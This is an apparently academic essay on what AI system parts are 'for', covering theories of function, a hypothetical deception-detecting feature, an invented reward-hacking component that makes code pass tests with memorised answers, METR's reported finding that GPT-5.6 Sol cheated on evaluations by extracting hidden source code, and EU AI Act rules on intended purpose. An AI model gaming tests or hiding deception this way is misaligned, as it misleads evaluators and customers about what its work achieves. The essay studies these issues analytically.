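The claim could mean that the company has connected the feature to an alarm that alerts the approver. The feature then only has to carry information about deception, and its function is in a system that includes the alarm. The claim could also mean that the model itself uses the feature when it deceives. This second reading is about a smaller system and needs more evidence.

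Geiger and colleagues give three conditions for saying that a part of a system represents something. The part must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information, and the part must be able to misrepresent the thing.

To show that the feature carries information about deception, the company needs a definition of deception that does not mention the feature. It also needs comparison cases in which the model describes a destructive command honestly or calls it harmless by mistake. If the feature is just as active in these cases, it may be responding to destructive commands or to false statements rather than to deception. The company should also test the feature on customers and commands that were not used to find it.

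To test whether the model uses the feature to deceive, the company has to swap activations between runs. If it does, inserting the feature's activation from a deceptive run into an honest one should make the model begin to misdescribe the command. If the text just becomes garbled, the swap has shown only that the activations affect the output.

Because misrepresentation is possible, some activations must count as errors. The company therefore can't reclassify every false alarm as real deception.

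Experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest two further precautions. The company should decide what kind of map to allow before it sees the results, and it should repeat the procedure on an untrained copy of the model. If it finds an equally accurate "deception feature" there, the accuracy comes from the procedure and is not evidence about the trained model.

Even if a feature passes all these tests, the model may be able to deceive without it, since Méloux and colleagues found many circuits that could produce the same behaviour. The feature being active can be a good reason to stop a command, but its inactivity is evidence of honesty only if the company has also measured how often the model deceives without activating it.

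## Functions from selection, training and design

An individual neuron in a trained network has a history, even though nobody decided what the neuron should do. Some philosophers think the right kind of history gives a part a function and a standard by which it can fail. They developed this idea for organs and animal behaviour, and others have recently applied it to neural networks.

### There because of what it does

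In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if two conditions hold, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives roughly as follows:

1. X is there because it does Z.
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and their blood gets pumped because they have hearts. Thumping doesn't explain why animals have hearts, so the analysis counts pumping, but not thumping, as the heart's function without referring to anyone's values.

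Wright wanted his analysis to cover both organs and artefacts, and critics such as Christopher Boorse objected that it was too broad. Suppose, for example, that a bug in the coding agent's logging software deletes the error reports that would have led an engineer to fix it. The bug meets both of Wright's conditions, because it persists as a result of deleting the reports, and the reports are deleted as a result of the bug being there. Yet few people would say that deleting error reports is the bug's function.

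Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander narrowed the first condition by requiring that natural selection explain why X is there. This gives the usual form of selected-effect functions. For Millikan, an item can have this basic kind of function only if it belongs to a family whose members are copies of earlier members, and the bug does not belong to one.

One objection to this is that William Harvey knew what hearts were for in the seventeenth century, before anyone had heard of natural selection. Millikan replies that her theory is about what functions are, not what people mean by the word. Neander thinks it is reasonable to analyse the concept of function, but that the concept to analyse is the one the relevant scientists use.

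Garson argues in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* that a trait need not be copied to have a function. He defines a trait's function as the activity that contributed to its being reproduced or retained over others in a population. His main example is the synapse, a connection between nerve cells. Synapses don't reproduce, but some survive at the expense of others. In experiments that Wiesel and Hubel published in 1963, kittens with one eye covered from birth developed a visual cortex in which most neurons responded only to the open eye. Disuse alone could not explain this, because kittens with both eyes covered kept the normal number of neurons that responded to either eye. The synapses from the open eye had apparently driven out the others. Garson concludes that the surviving synapses acquired a new function, carrying visual information to the rest of the brain.

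If retention were enough for a function, almost anything would have one. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but hardness is not their function. Garson answers that the rocks aren't a population, because one rock's survival doesn't affect the others. Neander asked him about rocks in a pile, where the hard ones grind down the soft ones. Garson calls this case much trickier, and suggests that in a real population each member affects many others, not just its neighbours.

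The bug raises the same difficulty. If engineers fix every bug they hear about, each bug's survival is independent of the others'. But if they have time to fix only ten a month, each bug that hides makes some other bug more likely to be fixed. The bugs then compete for survival across the whole program, and Garson needs a further reason to deny that hiding is a function of the bugs that survive.

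### What history provides and what it costs

A part's selection history is objective in a strong sense. The company's sales manager and the regulator may want different things from the part, but neither can change why it was retained. The history also explains malfunction, because a part that loses the ability it was selected for still has the same history. Garson calls functions "normative" because they allow for malfunction, but adds that this sense of the word has nothing to do with values or ethics.

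One drawback is that a new thing has no selected-effect function until selection has had time to operate. That may be acceptable for a mutation, but it is harder to accept for an invention. If the company writes a classifier by hand and installs it on Monday, the classifier has no history of selection when it blocks its first command that afternoon.

A classifier copied to another server keeps its selected-effect function, because the copy shares the original's history. But if a random-number generator happened to produce exactly the same file, the resulting classifier would have no selected-effect function, even though it would block and miss the same commands. If the original and the random duplicate developed the same fault, only the original would be malfunctioning. A defender of the theory can accept this because the coincidence will never occur, but it shows that the theory makes function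 depend on something no test of the classifier could reveal.

Theories that base functions on past selection must also specify which period of selection counts. Feathers may first have spread because of their role in mating displays, later because they kept animals warm, and later still because they helped with flight. Some philosophers therefore count only recent selection. The same question arises for language models, because developers first train them to predict text and then to give answers that people like. The function of a part that the first stage produced and the second left unchanged may depend on which stage counts.

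### From an error to a retained part

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) use an imaginary program called SmartCredit to illustrate training. Its programmers feed it old loan applications and score each output by how far it is from the rating a human assessor gave. The program then makes small changes to its weights, the strengths of its connections, to reduce the error. With other training data, the same initial program could have ended up predicting people's political affiliation.

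A small calculation shows how an effect can explain why a connection is there. Suppose that the coding agent's classifier contains a neuron whose activation happens to be 1 for destructive commands and 0 for harmless ones. A connection of strength w carries it to the output, which should also be 1 for destructive commands and 0 for harmless ones. For a destructive command the output is w, so the squared error is

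L = (1 − w)².

If w starts at 0.2, the error is 0.64. Training moves w a short way in the direction that reduces the error. With a step size of 0.1,

w_new = w − 0.1 × dL/dw = 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.36,

and the error falls to about 0.41. After many such steps w is close to 1. Now add a second neuron that is active for half of the destructive commands and half of the harmless ones. Some examples strengthen its connection and others weaken it, and once the first connection accounts for the labels, the second ends up near zero.

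The first connection is strong because it passed on information about which commands were destructive, and the classifier gets that information because the connection is strong, so both of Wright's conditions hold. In a deeper network, training adjusts the connections leading into the neuron in the same way, so the training history can explain why the neuron responds to destructive commands at all.

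Several philosophers use this kind of history to argue that a model's internal states represent things. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a paper that opposes the approach, attributes versions of it to Butlin, to Coelho Mollo and Millière, and to Goldstein and Levinstein. The shared argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some internal state of the model carries information about something outside the model.
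2. The model uses that information, and its outputs have a lower error as a result.
3. Training strengthens what lowers the error, so the state is there because it carried the information.
4. An effect that explains in this way why a part is there is the part's function.
5. So the state has the function of carrying that information.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how a system that has dealt only with text could have states that are about the world. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) summarises their answer as two conditions: the states must have the right causal and informational relations to the world, and a selection history that gives them the function of carrying this information. On their view, the system does not need direct contact with the world through senses or a body.

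Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, illustrate the first two steps with a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers trained separate programs, called probes, to read the state of each square from the model's activations, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Because a probe can compute some of the board state itself, researchers also edit the activations and check whether the model's next move changes to fit the edited board.

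Neither experiment supports the third step, because both test only the finished model. A state can carry information and affect the output now even if training produced it for another reason or as a by-product. To support a claim about the state's history, researchers would have to examine copies of the model saved during training and show that the state grew stronger when the information it carried reduced the error.

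The argument also leaves open which information the state has the function of carrying. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that training puts no direct pressure on a language model to represent the world, only to produce plausible or pleasing text. Coelho Mollo and Millière make their claim particularly for models fine-tuned with human feedback, where people rate the model's answers. Their claim seems reasonable when the raters know the subject, since they can mark down a fluent answer that is false. But if raters can't tell which answers are false, training strengthens whatever makes an answer convincing, and by the same argument the resulting states have the function of convincing raters.

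Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that language models are plausible sources of the kind of meaning that mental states have, but thinks the words they produce are meaningful because they belong to a language that already exists. The paper applies Millikan's theory to the words themselves. The relevant history of "delete" in the coding agent's output is then the history of how people have used it. That history may give the word a function, but it gives none to the neurons that produced the word.

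### Whether training is selection

Training changes weights in a calculated direction, whereas mutations are random with respect to what the organism needs. Goldstein and Levinstein, who compare training with artificial selection, discuss this difference. The difference doesn't seem to matter much, because a function of this kind requires an effect that explains why something was retained, and that explanation is no worse if the alternatives didn't arise at random.

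The lack of competition is a more serious difficulty. Under Hebb's rule, a connection between two neurons grows stronger when one frequently activates the other. Garson holds that this process alone creates no new functions, because no synapse grows stronger at another's expense. An ordinary gradient update looks similar. The calculation compares the present weights with slightly different ones, but these alternatives never exist to compete with the present weights, and one connection can grow stronger without any other growing weaker.

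Some parts of training do involve competition, either between possible outputs or between whole models. When a language model learns to predict text, each update makes the correct next word more probable and the other words less probable. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt the same task in several ways, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. This is close to learning by trial and error, which Garson and Millikan accept as a source of functions. A company may train ten versions of a model and keep the one with the best test results. The claim that training is selection is therefore stronger for outputs and whole models than for individual neurons.

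Other philosophers would drop the requirement of competition. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* describes theories on which a stabilising process such as learning from feedback is enough to give a part a function. The calculation with w above is a clear example of such a process. But the bug that deletes its own error reports also stabilises itself, so anyone who says neurons have functions on this basis has to explain why the bug doesn't have one too. They might require that the process adjust the part in response to its effects, which training does to w but nothing does to the bug.

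Selected-effect functions do not depend on minds in Searle's sense, even though people chose the training data and the reward, as breeders choose which dogs to mate. Once training has ended, it is a fact about the past which effects led to a part being kept, and the people who chose the reward can be wrong about it.

### Functions from plans

The problem of new functions is especially sharp for artefacts, so some philosophers start from design and use instead. Houkes and Vermaas analyse functions through use plans, which are series of actions with an object that should bring about some goal. To boil water, for example, a person fills a kettle, switches it on and waits. A designer usually works out the plan and communicates it to users. The object's function is the capacity that makes the plan work, provided the designer or user has good reason to believe the object has it. The company's new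 classifier can therefore have a function on Monday afternoon, because its engineers have a plan in which it blocks destructive commands and test results that justify believing it can.

If function ascriptions need good reasons, people can't give an object any function they like merely by wishing. Artiga reports that Houkes and Vermaas want a theory to require some measure of support for any function ascription, even when the object is broken, so a tea bag can't have the function of digging holes. Artiga doubts that the requirement holds in general, because nobody can say what physical properties would support an amulet's function of bringing luck. But the requirement is attractive for safety equipment. A sound test would be enough to give a classifier the function of blocking destructive commands, but a vendor's brochure would not. The classifier would still have that function if it failed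 to block one the following week.

Carrara and Vermaas use functions to determine when two artefacts count as the same. Ferrario (2025) explains in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* that their approach, "function+", identifies an artefact by its function, operational principle and normal configuration. The operational principle is the set of rules by which the artefact's parts combine to achieve its purpose, and the normal configuration is the arrangement of parts that engineers agree best embodies this principle. An aeroplane and a rocket both have the function of flying, but they differ in operational principle and normal configuration.

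Ferrario finds that function+ fits AI systems badly. One can state a technical function, such as predicting credit risk from financial data, but systems with this function have no common operational principle and usually no standard configuration. Developers also keep retraining them. Ferrario therefore replaces the operational principle with trustworthiness. A system has a profile of commitments, such as keeping its accuracy above 90% or its false-positive rate below 7.5% for every demographic group. Two systems of the same kind are identical if they have the same technical function and meet the same commitments to compatible degrees. For the coding agent, the company could commit to a classifier that misses no more than 5% of destructive commands. A retrained classifier that missed more would then fall short of a stated standard.

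However, replacing the operational principle with a commitment loses the explanation of how the parts achieve the result. A commitment only specifies the result, and Ferrario accepts that quite different models can satisfy the same one. The approach therefore sets a standard for the whole classifier but doesn't explain what any of its neurons is for.

### Parts that nobody designed

Hurshman argued in 2024 that parts of opaque neural networks have no functions derived from intentions. A watchmaker who fits a spring believes that it will drive the gears, and intends it to do so. Engineers who train a network have no comparable beliefs about its individual components, because those components emerge during training. If functions derived from intentions require such beliefs, the components have no functions of that kind. The argument doesn't rule out that they have selected-effect or causal-role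 functions.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* replies that intentions can give a component a function indirectly. A system has a deployment function if people design, deploy or use it for something. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if training rewarded it only for predicting text. A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F, even if no engineer knows that the component exists.

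The paper's example is ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans intended the concrete to withstand the sea but did not know about this mechanism. On this account, forming plates is still the minerals' function, because it helps the concrete do what the Romans intended.

This answers Hurshman if we accept that a part's function can derive from a purpose its makers had for the whole. The example is persuasive because we readily ask what the minerals do for the concrete. But the second half of the account is Cummins's analysis, with the people who deploy the system supplying the goal state. The paper claims to improve on Cummins because the system is supposed to behave in a certain way, so components that fail to make their characteristic contribution are malfunctioning.

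Cummins's analysis gives no function to a component that contributes nothing, so a component can be said to fail only by comparison with what is characteristic of it or of similar components. A neuron that usually responds to destructive commands but misses one is failing by the standard of its own usual behavior. The minerals in a bad batch of concrete fail by the standard of other batches. But if a neuron has never contributed anything and its network is the only one of its kind, deployment provides no standard. The account therefore explains occasional failures well, but it explains permanent failures only where there are similar parts that work.

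Deployment functions can also change suddenly, without any change in the weights. If the company starts selling its coding agent as a tool for teaching beginners, a component that makes its code slow but readable may acquire a function. The paper treats this dependence on current use as a strength. Interpretability researchers mostly want to predict failures and make models more useful, and the tasks that matter for this are the present ones, whatever training rewarded. This is a good argument about what researchers want to explain, but a weaker one about prediction, because what training rewarded may be the best available guide to what a model will do in an unfamiliar setting.

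### When training and design disagree

The accounts imply different functions for a model when training rewards something other than what the designers wanted, and the model learns to collect the reward without doing the intended task. Researchers call this reward hacking. Suppose the company wants its agent to write working programs. It can't inspect every program by hand, so during training it rewards each program that passes a set of automatic tests. These invented figures show the results for 1,000 programs.

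| | Passes the tests | Fails the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Program works | 700 | 20 |
| Program does not work | 180 | 100 |

The 20 working programs failed because of mistakes in the tests. The 180 defective ones passed because a component of the model, K, recognises the tests and makes the model write programs that return the expected answers without calculating anything. In 800 cases, the reward matched whether the program worked. In the other 200, it matched only the test results.

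If training counts as selection, then on a selected-effect account K has the function of getting programs through the tests, because it exists as a result of the rewards it earned by doing so. K therefore works properly when it gets a program through a test by deception, and malfunctions when it fails to recognise a test.

The designers intended the agent to write working programs, so that is its design function. Its function is the same under a use plan, since the customer plans to run the program and a program with memorised answers is useless for this. On the deployment account, the agent's function is also to write working programs. K contributes nothing to this, so it has no deployment function, but the agent malfunctions whenever K takes over.

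Under Ferrario's account, whether the agent meets the company's commitment depends on how the company words it. Of the agent's programs, 88% pass the tests but only 72% work, so the agent meets a commitment that 85% will pass the tests but not one that 85% will work.

On the causal-role account, K has a function relative to passing the tests but none relative to producing working programs. The company could confirm this by disabling K, which would reduce passes from 880 to 700 but leave the number of working programs at 720. The company would need its training records to establish why K is there, because the experiment could not rule out that K came from an earlier stage of training and merely survived this one.

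The part of the model that writes the 700 good programs also earned reward in training by passing tests, but it passed them by producing programs that worked. Producing working programs and passing tests belong to one causal chain, just as a heart pumps blood by contracting. The part's selected-effect function could be either effect, and the training history may not determine which if the two always occurred together for this part.

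These verdicts are consistent. The company and its regulator can agree that K is there because it passes tests and that nobody wanted it. The regulator can conclude from the design function that 180 of the programs are failures, and the selection history gives her a reason to expect more failures wherever the agent can recognise a test, including the tests in the company's safety case.

### Several functions at once

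| Account | Allows malfunction | Allows new functions | Depends on minds | Needs history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal role | No | Yes | Only if the goal state does | No |
| Selected effect | Yes | Only after selection | No, though people may do the selecting | Yes |
| Use plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only that somebody made the plan |
| Function+ with Ferrario's commitments | Yes, for the whole system | Yes | Yes | Not for the function, but a system's identity over time involves its past |
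| Deployment | Yes, but doubtful for parts that never worked | Yes | Yes | No |

No account gives the most convenient answer in every column, so it is tempting to accept several. Many philosophers of biology are already pluralists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pluralists hold that one notion of function explains why a trait is present and another explains how it contributes to what the organism can do. Garson accepts this, but he thinks his own theory should replace the older selected-effect theory, because both answer the same question and the older one contains a restriction that nobody has justified.

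That suggests a test for pluralism about AI systems. Two kinds of function can both be legitimate if they answer different questions. We can ask why K is there, what would happen without it, and what its makers wanted from the agent. These are different questions, and the company could be wrong about each. What the makers wanted depends on minds, but it's still a matter of fact, like the value of a banknote. So it is consistent to hold that a part has several functions, each objective in this sense.

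Pluralism stops being stable if someone insists on a single answer to what K is for. The facts about K's history and effects don't rank the accounts, so a pluralist who says that one of them gives K's real function needs a further reason. A pluralist also can't allow people to switch accounts within an argument. The company can truthfully say that its agent's function is to write working programs, if "function" means what the designers intended. It can also truthfully say that the agent performs its function in 88% of cases, if "function" means what training selected the agent to do. Together the two statements suggest that 88% of the agent's programs work, when only 72% do.

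## Malfunction, misuse and intended purpose

Because malfunction is failure to perform a function, people who disagree about what a thing is for will often disagree about whether it has malfunctioned. Suppose a customer tells the coding agent to free some space on her server, and the agent deletes a folder of old backups. The classifier and the approver both let the command through, and a month later she needs the backups. If the agent's function is to carry out instructions, it worked normally, because it freed some space. If its function is to do what customers want, it malfunctioned. If the company's instructions warn customers not to use the agent on a server that holds their only backups, the company will say that she misused it. Who pays for the lost files may depend on which of these descriptions is accepted.

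The International AI Safety Report 2026, a survey by independent experts, sorts risks partly by separating malicious use, in which somebody sets out to do harm with an AI system, from malfunctions, in which a system does harm that nobody intended. A criminal using a model to write fraudulent emails is an example of malicious use, and a medical chatbot recommending the wrong dose is an example of a malfunction. An event can also fit both descriptions. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for malware and the model writes some for a criminal anyway, the criminal has used the model maliciously and the refusal training has failed.

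### Whether software can malfunction

Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, argue that software can hardly malfunction. They distinguish two ways artefacts go wrong. An artefact dysfunctions if it performs its function less reliably or effectively than one can justifiably expect of its type. For example, a starter motor with a few missing teeth will sometimes fail to start the car. An artefact misfunctions if it can do its job but has a harmful side effect that it need not have. Their example is a film camera that took good pictures but overheated and could burn the photographer.

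Floridi and colleagues treat "without burning anyone" as a constraint on how a camera performs its function, rather than as part of the function itself. Including it in the function would make overheating an ordinary dysfunction, but they argue that nobody could finish the list of harms a camera has to avoid. They also count a side effect as a misfunction only if it is avoidable. A petrol car does not misfunction by polluting as long as no comparable car can run without polluting. They expect this judgement to change as cleaner cars become available at similar cost.

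Floridi and colleagues base their argument about software on the fact that all copies of a program contain the same instructions. Suppose a programmer wants a program that multiplies x by y but writes one that adds them. Every copy adds, so no copy is less reliable than the others, and none dysfunctions. The programmer made a design error. If one copy behaves differently, Floridi and colleagues attribute the difference to the hardware or to another program, such as the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions.

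They treat harmful side effects in the same way. In 2008 an update to the online game EVE Online included a file with the same name as the operating system's start-up file, and thousands of computers would not start. No copy of the update was worse than any other, so again the fault was in the design. At most, a type of software can misfunction compared with another type. If one word processor restarts whenever somebody mixes English and Hebrew in a certain way, and a rival with the same features does not, the first misfunctions in what they call a loose sense.

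### Models without a complete specification

The point about copies holds for trained models. If the company runs its classifier on 200 servers, each server has the same weights, so no copy is worse than the rest. A language model may give different answers to the same question because it chooses words partly at random, but its copies will do equally well over many questions.

The point about design errors is much harder to apply to the classifier. The product of two integers is defined for every pair, so anyone can check the programmer's code against what she was supposed to write, but nobody has defined "destructive command" for every possible command. The company has a set of labelled examples, a rough idea of what its customers would regret, and a commitment that the classifier will miss no more than 5% of destructive commands. No engineer wrote the classifier's rule, so no one can check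 it for a mistyped sign.

One defense of the argument is that the classifier's design is its weights. The classifier would then satisfy its design whatever it did, even if it passed a command that wipes a disk. Alternatively, the design could be the training data and procedure, so a miss would be a design error if better data would have prevented it. But better data would have prevented almost any particular miss, including those no competent engineer could have foreseen.

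It seems better to apply the definition of dysfunction to the classifier's miss rate. Floridi and colleagues note that a well-functioning anti-aircraft missile may still miss its target. By the company's standard, a classifier that misses one destructive command in 20 is working properly, even if the missed command destroys a customer's database.

Suppose many customers switch to a new database product, and the classifier begins to miss 12% of destructive commands because it does not recognise the product's commands for deleting data. The weights, hardware and compiler have not changed. The classifier falls short of the company's commitment, but it is odd to say that the engineers who trained it two years earlier made an error.

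de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can’t Software Malfunction?*, reply to the argument about software in general. They note that it would give software engineers wider responsibilities than the makers of other artefacts have. As they explain in *Understanding Software*, the argument presupposes that software is self-contained and fixes the behaviour of the machines that run it. They think neither is tenable for modern software, and that there is generally no single, clear answer to what failed, why it failed and who could have anticipated it. The classifier illustrates this well. It failed by the standard of the 5% commitment, and whoever had the job of monitoring its miss rate may have failed too, but the engineers who trained it may have done everything that anyone could reasonably ask of them.

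### Two standards for cars

Car engineers use separate international standards for two kinds of hazard. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour, where an electrical or electronic system departs from what its designers intended. ISO 21448 covers hazards from a function that works as specified but is inadequate for safe driving.

Suppose a car has an automatic emergency brake. ISO 26262 covers the hazard if a loose wire or a programming mistake stops the signal from reaching the brakes. ISO 21448 covers the hazard if the camera, software and brakes all meet their specifications but the car still fails to stop for a woman pushing a bicycle, because the system does not recognise that combination of shapes. ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver reading a newspaper because the car usually brakes by itself.

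Engineers who follow ISO 26262 can count a programming mistake as a source of malfunction without contradicting Floridi and colleagues, because the engineers compare a braking system with its designers' intentions, not with other copies of the same program.

Many failures of trained models resemble the bicycle case more than the loose wire. The classifier that does not recognise a new product's commands has no broken part, and its specification may never have mentioned such products. Engineers cannot settle whether such a function is sufficient by rechecking the system against the specification, because the specification may itself be wrong. Someone has to set a further standard, such as how much risk it is reasonable to impose on other people.

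### One model and three measurements

The choice of function can change a measurement by a factor of more than 20. In June 2026, the research organisation METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

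METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR counts a run as cheating if the model does better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

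The table gives METR's estimates. The last column shows how they can differ so much by giving the success rate for an invented example. In the example, the model makes ten attempts at a 30-hour task. It succeeds honestly in three, cheats in four and fails in three.

| Treatment of cheating runs | METR's time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Invented success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 3 out of 10, or 30% |
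| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 3 out of 6, or 50% |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated | 7 out of 10, or 70% |

In the hypothetical case, the model's time horizon could be below, at or above 30 hours, even though the model behaved exactly the same.

The figures of 11.3 and 270 hours differ because of a judgement about what the model is supposed to do in a run. A run in which the model finds the answer in the source code is a success if its function is to produce something that passes the hidden tests, but a failure if its function is to solve the problem by permitted means.

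Discarding the run involves judging the test. The function of a task in the test suite is to show whether the model can do work of a certain length. If the answer was available to copy, the task did not perform that function, so METR would have no more reason to use the result than to use a reading from a broken thermometer.

Each way of handling these runs has a drawback. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure may underestimate what it can do. Counting the run as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the run would do little harm if the model cheated at random, but it may well cheat more often on tasks it finds hard. Discarding runs also left METR without data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval is so wide.

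METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based partly on OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend.

The best way to treat cheating also depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who plans to buy working programs has good reason to count it as failure, but a reader who worries that a model will get around its restrictions should be interested in the cheating itself, since extracting hidden source code takes some skill.

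Whether a run counts as cheating depends partly on what the instructions disallow. METR thinks that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. But METR's definition of cheating also covers exploiting a bug that no instruction mentioned, and in those cases METR has to rely on an unwritten understanding of the task's purpose. Whether the model malfunctioned in the selected-effect sense depends instead on what OpenAI's training rewarded.

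### Intended purpose in European law

Regulators need a standard for judging functions before philosophers agree about them, and the European Union's AI Act provides one by referring to documents. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and the changes took effect on 27 July, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. The table summarises three definitions from the amended text, as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

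| Term | Meaning in the Act | What settles whether it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | The use that the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as specified in instructions, sales material and statements, and technical documentation | What the provider has written and said |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | A use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems | The provider's documents, and what people and other systems are likely to do |
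| Safety component | A component whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or whose failure or malfunctioning endangers them | The provider's documents, or the consequences of failure |

The provider is the person or body that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The definition of intended purpose includes sales material, which makes it harder for a provider to avoid responsibility by pointing to its instructions. If a provider advertises its agent as a way to clean up production servers, it will struggle to argue that using the agent on a production server was misuse.

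The definition of a serious incident covers an "incident or malfunctioning" that leads to death or certain other serious harms. An event can therefore qualify even if the system worked as documented.

The older definition of a safety component used the term "safety function" without explaining it. The amendment explains it by intended purpose, and a recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles) adds that the provider determines this purpose. For this part of the definition, the law has therefore adopted a design function based on the provider's intentions.

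The other part of the definition is closer to a causal-role account, because it concerns what happens when a component fails. Suppose one program in a lift keeps the doors from closing on people, and another shortens waiting times by deciding when the doors close. The first has a safety function because that is its intended purpose. The second is intended to save time, but it is still a safety component if its failure can trap somebody's arm, however the provider describes it.

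A new article excludes systems used solely for purposes such as convenience, automation or service efficiency that do not concern safety, though the next paragraph qualifies this exclusion by reference to failure or malfunctioning. The article refers to a system's use and the recital to its intended use, which may differ if customers come to rely on a convenience feature for their safety. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* gives 2 August 2028 as the date from which the exclusion applies, so there is no settled practice yet.

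### When somebody changes the purpose

Under Article 25 of the Act as adopted in 2024, a deployer or other party who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. This could apply to a hospital that buys a program for summarising letters and uses it to rank emergency patients. The hospital is misusing the program according to the seller's documents, but ranking patients is the purpose the hospital chose, so by that standard the program malfunctions if it ranks a dying patient last.

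*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) uses function+ to interpret the Act's rules about change. Function+ identifies an artefact by its function and the way it is supposed to work. Under the Act, a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the initial assessment and it either alters the intended purpose or affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems. According to a recital, a system modified in this way should count as new and undergo a new assessment.

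Ferrario imagines a program that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how it explains its decisions. The provider insists that it is the same system and that its accuracy is stable, but many clinicians disagree. On Ferrario's account, it is no longer the same system unless the provider had planned for these changes in its commitments and the program's overall trustworthiness has held up.

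Whether a retrained program is still the same system matters for malfunction because the standard belongs to a particular system. If it is the same system, the hospital can complain that it no longer meets the commitments that applied when the hospital bought it. If it is a new one, those commitments may no longer apply. A provider could escape an inconvenient standard by claiming that the program is new, but it would then need a new assessment under the Act, which takes time and money.

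Ferrario also argues that the Act has no criterion for when two high-risk systems on the market at the same time count as the same. He imagines an airport authority choosing between two equally accurate face-recognition systems from one vendor, one of which is faster and much more expensive. He would compare their purposes, their commitments and an overall level of trustworthiness that combines properties like accuracy, safety and fairness. A combined level is convenient, but a gain in accuracy could hide a loss of safety. Ferrario accepts that the weight given to each property depends on the context and the designer, and he wants providers to declare and justify the weights.

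### Models for every purpose

The standard is weak when a model has no particular purpose. Ferrario suggests that ChatGPT may be for answering questions, automating work and comforting people on a bad day. Its technical function is to generate text from prompts, but users also give it social roles, such as therapist.

If a provider states that its model is for generating text, the model almost never malfunctions, because false text is still text. If the provider states that the model is for helping with anything a user wants, many disappointing answers become malfunctions and almost no use counts as misuse. Ferrario recommends that providers describe purposes precisely enough to test and that they list non-compliant uses. Such a list defines misuse, but it does not specify how well the model must perform in the remaining uses.

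The amended Act deals with one such problem by considering more than a system's intended purpose. New bans, which apply from December 2026, cover AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks them if generating such material is the system's intended purpose, or if it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of how the system works and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The maker of a general image generator therefore cannot defend itself just by showing that its documents describe a tool for making posters. A deployer breaks the bans only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, and the recitals exclude accidental generation.

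### Whether a documented purpose is objective

A documented purpose depends on minds, as the value of a banknote does, but it is still a matter of fact. The company and the regulator can read the same instructions and advertisements, and either can be wrong about what they contain. The documents may be hard to interpret where they conflict, but many facts about texts are hard to establish.

But the documents show only what the provider has publicly committed to. They don't show what the system contributes to anything, why training produced its parts, what customers use it for, or whether the provider chose a good standard. A provider benefits from describing its product narrowly when it expects complaints and broadly when it wants sales, even when the description is public.

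Publication is still quite useful because it sets the standard before anyone knows which failures will occur. If the coding agent deletes a customer's only backups on Tuesday, a warning the company adds to its instructions on Wednesday can make the next such deletion a case of misuse, but not Tuesday's.

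## How an institution comes to have a function

A company can write down what its safety board is for, just as it can for its product. But that does not give the board the means to do its job, since the board can stop a release only if managers treat its refusal as binding.

### Counting as a veto

Searle analyses powers like this with the formula "X counts as Y in context C". X is a person, object or event, Y is a status, and C is the setting in which the status holds. In an example from Smit and Buekens (2023), a particular line counts as the goal line during a game of football. At the company that sells the coding agent, a vote against a version by three of the five board members counts as a refusal in the release process, but not at a dinner party. The Y in one use of the formula can be the X in another. Three raised hands count as a vote, the vote counts as a refusal, and the refusal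 counts as a ban on releasing the version.

A status carries rights and duties, which Searle calls deontic powers. The American president has the right to veto legislation and the duty to deliver a message on the state of the union. Similarly, the board has a duty to review a version and the right to refuse it, and the managers have a duty to wait. For Searle, anyone who recognises such a duty has a reason to act that doesn't depend on what she wants. A sales manager who will lose her bonus if the launch slips still has a reason to hold the version back.

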